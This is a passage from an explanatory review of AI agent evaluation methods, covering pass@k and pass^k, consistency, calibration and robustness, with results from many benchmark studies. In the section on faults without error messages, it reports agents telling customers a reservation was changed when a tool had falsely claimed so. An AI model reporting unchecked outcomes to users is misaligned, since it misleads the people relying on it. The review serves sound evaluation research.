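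They propose conditional-on-state scoring, which counts a call as correct if it follows properly from the number the model actually has. They applied it to saved outputs without running the models again. Under the fixed reference, accuracy was 100 percent lower after a mistake than before one. Under the new rule, it was about 15 percent lower for llama-3.1-8b-instant and 32 percent lower for allam-2-7b, so most of the apparent drop had come from the original scoring rule.

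The exact percentages deserve little weight because the 89 percent intervals are wide, running from 2 to 27 percent for the first model and from 7 to 50 percent for the second. Copying a number is also an easy test of tool-call arguments. And allam-2-7b tended to apply the odd-even rule backwards, so we can learn little from its errors about an agent that understands its task.

Noorain and colleagues acknowledge that, under conditional scoring, a high score no longer implies success. A model that follows the rule perfectly from a wrong number gets credit for each step and still ends with the wrong answer. The measure can show whether an agent continues to reason well after a mistake, but an evaluator also needs to check the outcome.

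Recovery is easier to observe when the agent can look up the right information again. An airline agent that searches for flights on the wrong date can search again with the right date and book the flight in the reference. Strictly matching the sequence of calls would penalize the extra search, but checking the final state would pass the attempt. *AI Agent Systems* proposes a recovery rate based on whether an agent still succeeds after a tool fails. The benchmark that accompanies *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* records success on the first try separately from success after a repair, so developers can see how often an agent makes mistakes and how well it corrects them.

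### Whether accurate calls go with completed tasks

An agent can fail most of its tasks even when almost all its tool calls run without error. On EmailBench, 99.7 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 calls ran without an observed failure, but it passed only 33.5 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 had the same share of error-free calls and passed 29.6 percent.

Some of the gap on EmailBench comes from faults in the benchmark. In 54 of the 206 tasks, the agents lacked a tool or the right user's data, but this doesn't explain the low pass rate, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did even worse on the other 152 tasks, passing 28.3 percent. The simulated mailbox may have mattered more. It didn't fully reflect the agent's changes, so an agent that checked its work could see emails in their old places. In one failed attempt, the agent sorted some emails, started listing messages again, created a second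 set of the same folders and ran out of steps after 29 calls. Singh and colleagues can't tell how much of that failure came from poor planning and how much from the mailbox.

Although call success was nearly useless for predicting how many tasks an agent would complete, it had some value for predicting which agents would complete more. Across the eight model configurations, the published figures give a correlation of 0.84 between the share of calls that ran without error and the share of tasks passed. GPT-5 was lowest on both measures, with 92.1 percent of calls running without error and 20.9 percent of tasks passed. This evidence is weak because there were only eight configurations, each was run once, and several belong to the same model family.

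*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) tested 17 model configurations on Toolathlon, a benchmark with 108 tasks and 604 tools from real applications. Across models, it found no significant correlation between success and the frequency of errors during tool execution. Within most models, though, attempts with call errors succeeded less often than attempts without them.

These two results are compatible. One model may explore more, trigger more errors and learn from the error messages, while another may make few errors because it gives up early. Within a single model's attempts, errors could be associated with failure because they cause it. But difficult tasks also produce more of both, which would create the same pattern even if the errors were harmless. Comparing passing and failing attempts at the same task would better separate these explanations. Calls to tools that don't exist may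 be a more useful warning sign than execution errors, since the leading models made few of them. All the models in this experiment date from 2025.

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents with a higher tool invocation rate also complete more tasks, but this is partly because the rate's calculation includes task completion. The agents operate a desktop computer and can either click and type or call a tool. Human reviewers judged that a tool would help on 250 of the 361 tasks, so the recommended choice was to use one on those tasks and not on the rest. The tool invocation rate is the share of all tasks on which the agent made the recommended choice and also completed the task. It can't exceed the completion rate, so an agent that always makes the recommended choice but completes 40 percent of tasks scores 40 percent.

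Dividing the tool invocation rate by the completion rate would measure the agent's choices more fairly, by showing how often it chose as recommended on the tasks it completed. Jia and colleagues also compared agents with and without tools, which avoids the problem. With a limit of 15 steps, tools raised the completion rate of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3 to 20.4 percent. With a limit of 50, they raised Claude 4 Sonnet's rate only from 40.1 to 43.3 percent. Tools clearly helped, but this doesn't establish that an agent with more accurate calls completes more tasks.

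### How attempts fail in ThinkingBox

ThinkingBox is a test environment for business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or granting an employee access to software. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it to run agents 20 times on each of 507 tasks, mainly to see how often the agents could repeat a success. The researchers graded the final state of the databases and, on 30 tasks, also the agent's last message. Agents could take any route that led to the right state without unwanted changes.

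Many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid calls that changed the database. Yet when the researchers gave each failed attempt one main label, "tool usage" accounted for an average of 79.9 percent of failures across 14 models. Wrong database updates made up 10.3 percent, incomplete or contradictory interactions with the user 7.0 percent, and attempts without a required change 2.9 percent.

These findings are compatible because ThinkingBox's "tool usage" category covers more than malformed calls. It also includes failing to recover from a tool error, ignoring an unmet precondition and carrying on after an unsuccessful lookup. Suppose an employee requests access that requires her manager's approval. The agent's lookup of the approval fails, but it grants access anyway with a valid call and tells the employee that everything is ready. The attempt ends cleanly after a valid change, and it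 also fits the "tool usage" category. If the agent made five calls and only the lookup failed, 80 percent of its calls ran without error.

How broadly a study defines tool failures affects comparisons with other studies. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026), which tests agents that support manufacturing decisions, uses "tool use" only for invalid calls, such as calls with made-up arguments. It has separate categories for failing to look up a necessary item and for combining correct values in the wrong way. A large share of an agent's failures could count as tool failures under ThinkingBox's definition and none under this one.

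The shares are also misleading for comparing models, because they describe only the failures. Multiplying them by each model's failure rate gives a better comparison:

| Model | Attempts that failed | "Tool usage" as a share of failures | "Tool usage" as a share of all attempts | Wrong updates as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 96.4% | 32% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 89.6% | 31% | 2.9% |
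| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 97.0% | 40% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.7% | 69.8% | 40% | 2.7% |
| o3-pro | 80.7% | 67.4% | 54% | 22% |

"Tool usage" failures made up a much larger share of all failures for Claude Opus 5 than for o3-pro, because Claude Opus 5 rarely failed in any other way. It still had fewer of them per attempt than o3-pro. Wrong updates may be more common than the figures in the last column, because an attempt with both a failed lookup and a wrong update gets only one label.

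The labels also don't prove that tool problems caused the failures. Agents probably have failed lookups in successful attempts too. A failed lookup would be a much weaker warning sign if half of the successful attempts contained one than if only a twentieth did. A developer who wants to use such errors to predict failure has to count them in both successful and failed attempts.

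## Success once and success every time

An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that uses real business software, a Qwen model earned 80 percent of the points in one attempt and 10 percent in another. A completion rate based on one attempt per task can't show this variation, so an evaluator who wants to measure it has to repeat each task and decide how to summarize the results.

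### At least one success, or all of them

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. When k = 1, both equal the completion rate.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know p and has only n attempts, of which c succeeded. The standard estimators are

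pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The formula for pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt passed. Suppose an agent passes three of five attempts and k is 2. Of the ten possible pairs, three contain two passes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9. Both estimators are unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the experiment they average out to the true value. A benchmark's score is the mean of the estimates for its tasks.

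Li and colleagues, who built ThinkingBox, credit the pass@k estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code. The estimator suits that work because a programmer can generate several solutions, run the tests and keep one that passes. Customer service rarely works this way. If an agent refunds the wrong booking, a correct second attempt doesn't bring the money back. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service agents in τ-bench.

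Two agents with the same completion rate can differ on both measures. Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and never solves the others, while an erratic agent has an 80 percent chance of solving each task. The steady agent's pass^8 and pass@8 are both 0.80. The erratic agent's pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and its pass@8 is almost 1. Both agents would score around 80 percent on a single run of the benchmark.

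Pass^k describes repeated attempts at one task and is easy to misapply to a series of different customers. If eight customers bring tasks drawn at random, each agent has the same 17 percent chance of serving all eight correctly. The steady agent has an advantage because a company can find out which tasks it fails and send those to a person.

### Reading too much into ten runs

In *AgentWorld*, a framework for testing agents on simulated users with different personalities, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. They calculate a pass^8 of 2.2 percent and interpret it as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. The arithmetic is right, since C(8, 8) / C(10, 8) is 1/45. But an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 has a 16.8 percent chance of eight successes in a row, more than seven times their figure.

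The estimator is still unbiased. With ten runs and k = 8, it can take only four values, and most of them are far from the truth:

| Successes in ten runs | Estimate of pass^8 | How often this happens if the true rate is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 9 | 20% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 11% |

These estimates average 16.8 percent when weighted by how often they occur, but the estimate for a single task is too noisy to read as a probability. Raising the observed rate of 0.8 to the eighth power gives a more plausible figure, but it is also very uncertain, because eight successes in ten are compatible with true rates from about 49 to 94 percent, and therefore with a pass^8 from less than 1 percent to more than 60 percent.

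AgentWorld's own experiment has the same weakness. On a task about refund eligibility, a customer-support agent passed 14 or 15 of 16 reruns, depending on the simulated user's personality. The corresponding pass^8 estimates are 0.23 and 0.50, so one extra success more than doubled the estimate.

Averaging over many tasks removes much of this noise. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of text-generating models, recommends at least two to four times as many runs as k for a stable pass@k on a whole benchmark. AgentWorld's 16 reruns meet the lower end of that range for k = 8, but the estimate for an individual task can still be noisy.

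### Results on ThinkingBox

ThinkingBox has enough tasks and repetitions to avoid most of these problems. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of its 507 business tasks. The test environment restores the databases before each attempt. The simulated user follows the same instructions every time, but its wording varies, so the conversation differs slightly between attempts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
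|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra is close to the steady agent and Kimi-K3 to the erratic one, though their completion rates differ by only one percentage point. On three-quarters of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed every attempt or failed every attempt, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 of the 507. Claude Opus 5 is also fairly steady. If it had a 66.5 percent chance of passing each attempt at every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on only about 0.03 percent of tasks.

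Qwen3.8-27B solved almost nine in ten tasks at least once, more than Claude Opus 5 did. Its pass@20 suggests that retries could make it very capable, but only if there is a way to identify which attempt succeeded. The benchmark also resets the databases between attempts, whereas in a real company, a second attempt would start with any changes the failed one had made.

The published pass^20 figures are somewhat too high. With 20 runs, the unbiased formula counts only tasks that the agent passed every time. Li and colleagues instead raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, to distinguish between weak models that rarely pass a task every time. A task with 19 successes then counts as 0.36 of a task. Qwen3.8-27B passed 7.5 percent of tasks on all 20 runs, but its published figure is 10.93 percent. Claude Opus 5's published figure equals the share of tasks it passed every time,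 although even one task with 19 successes would have raised it, so the column may mix the two formulas.

Some failures may have nothing to do with the agent. Li and colleagues count technical errors as failures, and if these affected 1 percent of attempts at random, a perfect agent would pass all 20 attempts on only 82 percent of tasks. A wrong answer key can make it look as if the agent fails a task every time.

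### Margins of error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work an agent might do, so a completion rate needs a confidence interval even when each task is repeated many times. Li and colleagues report a 95 percent interval of 62.8 to 70.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. Treating all 10,140 attempts as independent would have wrongly narrowed the interval to about 65.6 to 67.4 percent, a quarter of the width.

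The 20 attempts at a task usually have similar results, so they aren't independent, and Li and colleagues cluster them by task. They draw 507 tasks at random from the benchmark, with some appearing several times and others not at all, and keep all 20 attempts for each task they draw. Then they calculate the completion rate and repeat the procedure many times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of these rates.

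Repeating tasks does little to narrow this interval if the agent is steady. The margin for Claude Opus 5 would have been about 4.1 points in either direction with one attempt per task, and is 3.7 with 20. For the more erratic Kimi-K3, it falls from 4.3 points to 3.1. An evaluator who wants to know how well an agent handles new tasks of the same kind should spend the budget on more tasks, but repetitions are necessary to find out how steady the agent is.

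### How many runs a comparison needs

Developers often ask a narrower question: whether one agent is better than another on a fixed set of tasks. The main source of error in this comparison is random variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks.

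The gap between a combination's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of two or three points between single runs may therefore be due only to chance. Scores still varied at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next word, partly because of small differences in how the hardware computes. This setting also lowered one model's average score from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

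Halving the difference that a comparison must detect quadruples the number of runs it needs. For a typical amount of variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of five points takes two runs of each agent, two points take nine, and one point takes 36. These figures assume an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With 500 tasks per run, detecting a one-point difference would take 36,000 attempts across the two agents.

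On a single task, even large differences can take many runs to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which repeatedly tests coding agents on one task, estimates that it takes about 21 runs of each version to detect the effect of a model upgrade, and 39 to 113 to tell apart agents built on the same model.

Statistical significance doesn't always rule out luck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value from a single run of each method describes those runs and can't establish that the methods themselves differ. This is a serious concern when something affects a whole run, such as a faulty server or notes that the agent carries from one task to the next. If tasks succeed or fail independently, a test that compares the agents task by task accounts for the luck of individual attempts, and a large enough difference between two runs can be good evidence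 that the methods differ. The same work describes an average lead of 0.054 on a group of tasks that included a lead of 0.300 on one task, so it helps to check the results for each task before trusting an average.

### A score for consistency

Pass^k mixes ability with repeatability, because an agent that rarely succeeds can't often succeed eight times in a row. To measure repeatability separately, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, in a study published at the ICML conference in 2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had no known faults and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and file handling. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

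The twelve measures fall into four groups: consistency, predictability, safety and the robustness ratios. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is reported separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

Outcome consistency, the measure closest to pass^k, is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that passed. It is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. The steady agent would score 1, and the erratic agent, with p = 0.8 on every task, would score 0.36.

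An agent that does nothing would also score 1, provided that doing nothing never passes. Rabanser and colleagues intend the measure to be independent of ability, but this makes trends hard to interpret. If the first version of an agent never solves a task, the second solves it half the time and the third solves it every time, consistency drops from 1 to 0 and then returns to 1, although each version is better than the one before. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Some of the smaller models' consistency might instead come from failing the same tasks every time.

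The formula is also biased upward when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of passing a task should score 0. With five runs it can't pass exactly half the time, so its lowest possible score is 0.04 and its average is 0.2. In general, using five runs raises the expected score by a fifth of the true score's distance from 1, so the erratic agent would average 0.49 instead of 0.36. An evaluator can remove the bias by multiplying the measured score by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, which turns a score of 0.6 into 0.5. The bias matters less for comparisons within the study, where every model had five runs, than for comparisons with studies that used a different number.

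Even with this upward bias, outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary from the same project, also reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Because pass^k gives no credit for failing a task every time, the gap is stronger evidence that agents often fail tasks they can solve.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared how agents went about each task across runs. The agents mostly chose similar kinds of action but took them in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied greatly, especially on GAIA. A different order matters to an auditor who needs to retrace the steps, but not to a customer who gets the right refund. For creative or exploratory work, Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out the measure of how consistent the steps are, because consistency may be undesirable there.

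The study's main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose considerably. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. But outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, and several of the robustness ratios were already near their maximum. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark. It is stronger evidence that accurate agents can still be inconsistent than of any particular rate of progress.

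### Whether agents know when they will fail

An inconsistent agent is easier to use if it can warn people about its likely failures. To test for this ability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task to rate its confidence that it had succeeded. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, on about 80 percent of the tasks for which it reports 80 percent confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure.

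The difference between calibration and discrimination matters to a company that wants a person to check only the doubtful cases. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and reports 70 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly in Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

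An agent can get a high overall predictability score even if it can't tell its successes from its failures. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50 percent confidence gets 0.75. One that succeeds 95 percent of the time and always reports 95 percent gets about 0.95. Neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, so the second scores higher only because it succeeds more often.

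Grading errors can also make an agent look less predictable than it is. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and is confident in its answer looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the original 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones, predictability improved more than any other part of reliability. Consistency did not reliably improve, as one would expect if a faulty key makes the same correct answer fail every time.

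### Why the same agent succeeds and fails

Small differences early in an attempt can decide its outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same model, both at temperature zero, that began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning about a bug report. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first, the model looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the problem.

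In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues tried to separate the causes of inconsistency in agents that operate a desktop computer. They used OSWorld, where one strong agent based on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78 percent and a pass^10 of about 36 percent. They tested randomness, unclear instructions and changes of plan as possible causes.

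Most of the experiments ran each task three times and counted it as reliably solved if all three attempts passed. This is a generous standard, since an agent with an 80 percent chance of passing each attempt meets it about half the time. Comparisons between two settings used the number of tasks that became reliably solved, b, and the number that stopped being so, c. McNemar's test uses (b − c)² / (b + c) to check whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce. Because each task is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between tasks don't add noise to the comparison.

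Removing randomness from the models' choice of words had mixed effects. Pass^3 rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a Qwen model. Even without that randomness, all three agents passed some tasks in one attempt and failed them in another.

Clearer instructions and feedback helped more. The table shows pass^3 for three stronger models.

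| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Original instructions, with retries and feedback | Clarified instructions, with a plan refined twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% | 66.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% | 42.4% |

The gains from clarification need careful interpretation because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the grading code to help rewrite the instructions, which gave the agents more information about what the grader would check. Some of the apparent inconsistency probably came from agents choosing between two reasonable readings of a vague request when the grader accepted only one. A company could get a similar benefit by having its agent ask customers what they mean.

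Retries with feedback gave Kimi 2.5 its largest gain, but the result is a poor measure of how well it works without help. The agent could retry up to five times, and after each failure a simulated user explained what was wrong, using information from the grader. Retries without an explanation raised Kimi 2.5's score only to 49.6 percent. Even then, the agent needed some signal that it had failed, and a customer may not notice a failure until later.

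Plans drawn from earlier attempts helped GPT-5 most. After several attempts at a task, a program summarized what had worked and what had gone wrong, and the agent followed the resulting plan in later attempts. The program had the pass/fail results of those attempts, so the findings overstate how well this would work where nobody checks whether attempts succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less reliable after the first round and almost recovered after the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the summaries missed part of what it had done because it often solved tasks by writing code, whose effects don't always appear on the screen.

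## Robustness to changed wording, tools and conditions

Repeating a task under the same conditions shows how consistent an agent is. To measure robustness, an evaluator changes only one thing between runs, such as the wording of the request, the format of the tools' data or how reliably the tools respond, and compares completion rates. A large drop is evidence that the agent depended on a detail that shouldn't have mattered.

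### Rewordings, new formats and faults

Rabanser and colleagues use the ratio introduced earlier, which divides the completion rate under changed conditions by the original rate and is capped at 1. They calculate it separately for wording, environment and faults, then average the three values. For the wording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The environment test changed how the tools presented information. In the airline tasks, for example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. In the fault test, a program intercepted the tool calls and gave each a 20 percent chance of a fault, usually a timeout, a server error or a "too many requests" error.

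Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and to environment changes. Their scores for changed wording differed much more, especially on GAIA's research tasks, where several models lost a lot of accuracy. Most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less damage there because the agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas on GAIA it can lead the agent to start a different web search. Another reason may be that the simulated customer's wording already varies between the original airline runs.

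The fault test was probably milder than a 20 percent fault rate suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of success, although their text attributes these retries to the agent. All three retries fail 10.5 percent of the time, so only about 2 percent of calls would return a fault to the agent. An agent making ten calls in an attempt would have an 81 percent chance of never encountering a fault. If the experiment ran this way, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that agents can cope with unreliable tools.

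### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose rewording the tasks lowers one agent's completion rate from 40 to 38 percent and another's from 90 to 72 percent. The ratio of the reworded rate to the original rate is 0.95 for the first agent and 0.80 for the second, but the second completes more tasks with either wording. The ratio is mainly useful to the second agent's developer, who learns that the agent lost a fifth of its successes when the wording changed.

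Subtracting the two rates has the opposite weakness. An agent that starts at 10 percent can lose at most 10 percentage points, so it would look robust even if the change made it fail every task. To avoid this, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) divide by the original score in *AgentPerturb*. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon. Each task had 12 changed versions, in which some information was missing, irrelevant or wrong. The table shows four of the models. The APEX-Agents scores include partial credit.

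| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, changed | Ratio | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 0.94 | 34.0 | 29.7 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 0.96 | 32.0 | 24.1 | 0.75 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 0.98 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 0.53 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 0.76 |

Kimi-K3 had the highest ratio of all ten models on APEX-Agents, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than twice as high in both conditions. Luck may have inflated Kimi-K3's ratio, because its original score comes from only 25 attempts, compared with 300 for its changed score, and an unusually low original score would raise the ratio. The original score does seem low, since the older Kimi-K2.6 got 68 on the same tasks. The ten models' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated, so a high ratio on one kind of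 work is a poor guide to the ratio on another.

Capping the ratio at 1 also biases it downward. Suppose a change has no effect on an agent, but by chance the agent passes 20 of the 26 airline tasks in one run and 18 in the other. If it passed 20 of the original tasks, its ratio is 0.90. If it passed 20 of the changed tasks, its ratio is 1.11, which the cap reduces to 1. The average of these two results is 0.95, although the agent's true ratio is 1.

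Differences like this are common with only 26 tasks. An unaffected agent with a 70 percent chance of passing each task would score about 0.94 on average with one run in each condition, or about 0.97 with five runs. The cap would lower a more consistent agent's score by less, so the robustness score partly measures consistency. Removing the cap and reporting a confidence interval would largely solve this problem.

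The ratio can also be near 1 when the agent passes different tasks under the changed conditions. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on operating phone apps. Each model attempted each task once with step-by-step instructions and once with only a short statement of the goal, which makes 1,859 pairs of attempts. The models succeeded 639 times with the detailed instructions and 655 times with the short ones, so the capped ratio for shortening the instructions is 1. Yet in 442 pairs only one of the two attempts succeeded, 213 times with the detailed instructions and 229 times with the short ones. Some of these results would have changed even if the same instructions had been repeated. An evaluator can find out how many by also repeating the original tasks and counting how often their results change.

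### Whether a reworded task is still the same task

A lower score after rewording shows that the agent lacks robustness only if the task stayed the same. If 5 percent of the reworded tasks ask for something different but the answer key doesn't change, an agent that follows every instruction correctly will score about 0.95.

Rewording can also make a task easier. Rabanser and colleagues give an example for GAIA in which the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. One reworded version names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. The only filtering they describe removes stray formatting and versions shorter than ten characters.

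Checks of whether paraphrases keep the original meaning have produced very different results. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) studies robots that follow written instructions. An LLM judge and a similarity score had approved all the paraphrases, but a human reviewer judged that 78 of the 240 they checked (32 percent) changed the task. The standard was strict, since a paraphrase passed only if a robot doing exactly what the original said would also be doing exactly what the paraphrase said. The reviewer also worked alone and knew the study's hypotheses. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators checked 328 paraphrases and judged that 319 kept the original meaning.

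*AgentRobustBench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check 50 requests with added typos, 50 reworded requests and 50 reworded tool descriptions, and it found no change of intent in any of them. This is weaker evidence than a human check, because an LLM judge had also approved the robot instructions that the reviewer later rejected. Finding no errors in a sample of 50 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7 percent.

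Faulty paraphrases probably don't explain the whole effect of rewording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds that models' question-answering performance varies with the wording even when several LLM judges have to agree that each version is equivalent. Still, the size of a drop is hard to interpret until people have checked the versions. Checkers would work most efficiently by starting with the versions that several good agents fail, as long as they also review a random sample of the rest. Otherwise they would remove only the faulty versions that lower scores and keep those that make a task easier.

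### Faults without an error message

Most of the faults in Rabanser and colleagues' test produce an error message, so the agent has a reason to try again. A fault that produces no error message is harder to handle. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made an airline tool report that it had changed a reservation when it had not. It used only tasks that the same agent had already solved without this fault. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed.

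Few of these 101 agents had ignored evidence, since only 17 had seen the unchanged reservation before they relied on the false report. Another 27 saw it afterward, and 57 never saw it. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the report only once, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it and relied on the report in all 30. The test therefore mostly measures whether an agent checks its work. The setup also affects whether it checks. In a paired experiment, removing a cue to look at the reservation again raised the number of runs that relied on the report from 76 of 115 to all 115.

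Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered the tools available to Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered the model's success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding a nonexistent one lowered it by only about five points. These figures are rough because each comes from about 20 altered tasks. The difference is probably because a missing tool is obvious, whereas a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error.

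They also read 30 attempts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. Because they read only failures, this count doesn't show how often the agent noticed a problem and dealt with it.

### Duplicated actions

Error messages can also mislead an agent, because a call that timed out may have worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* measures the consequences on two tasks with an agent based on Gemini Flash-Lite. In the customer task, the agent creates a customer record, activates it and sends exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it enters an invoice and creates a matching record. The experimenters ran each task 25 times at each fault level and counted duplicated actions separately from success.

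| Fault level | Customer task: success | Customer task: runs with a duplicate | Invoice task: success | Invoice task: runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| Medium | 84% | 44% | 96% | 52% |
| High | 64% | 72% | 96% | 76% |

Even the low fault level included some timeouts, so the fall from 92 to 64 percent compares few faults with many. With only 25 runs, a result of 64 percent is also compatible with true rates from about 45 to 80 percent. The prompt told the agent to retry failed calls without checking whether they had worked, so the results reflect that rule more than the model's own judgment.

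The invoice task shows why it matters to count duplicated actions separately. The agent's success rate at the high fault level was 96% of its rate at the low level, which looks robust, but it duplicated an action in three-quarters of the high-fault runs.

In the customer task, 16 of 25 runs succeeded and 18 had duplicates, so at least nine successful runs had duplicates. The task's stated success condition covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages. When a program checked the actual state before each retry, the duplicate rate at the high fault level fell to 20 percent on both tasks, and every run succeeded.

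### Whether the changes resemble real use

A robustness score is informative about deployment only if the tested changes resemble those an agent will meet there. Rabanser and colleagues note that their tests leave out database migrations, new versions of a company's software interfaces and documents whose layout changes. Harder changes can give quite different results. On the 15,456 altered cases in *ToolRobustBench* (2026), agents that did well on the original tasks often failed, especially when the alteration changed what a tool returned. The benchmark's tools still run locally and can't reproduce everything live services do.

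Most tests change one thing at a time, which helps identify the cause of a failure. But in real use, a customer may write a confusing message just as a tool stops responding. *ToolRobustBench* also includes combined changes and finds that an agent's result on a combination can't be inferred from its result on the more damaging change alone.

The rewordings may be unrealistic too, because language models usually write them. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes simulated users as unreliable substitutes for real ones. A company with an agent already in service can take rewordings from customers' messages and faults from its logs. Choosing a stronger model does not reliably make an agent more robust. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which adds noise to users' messages and tools' responses, finds no strong correlation between reasoning ability and robustness, and Xu and colleagues found only a weak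 one.

The logs also show how often each kind of problem occurs in use, whereas the evaluator chooses the rate of injected faults. Suppose one agent completes 90 percent of tasks when the tools work normally and 72 percent when they malfunction, while another completes 86 and 84 percent. The second has a much better robustness ratio, but it completes more tasks overall only if the tools malfunction for more than a quarter of requests. If they malfunction for 5 percent, the first agent completes about 89 percent of tasks and the second about 86.

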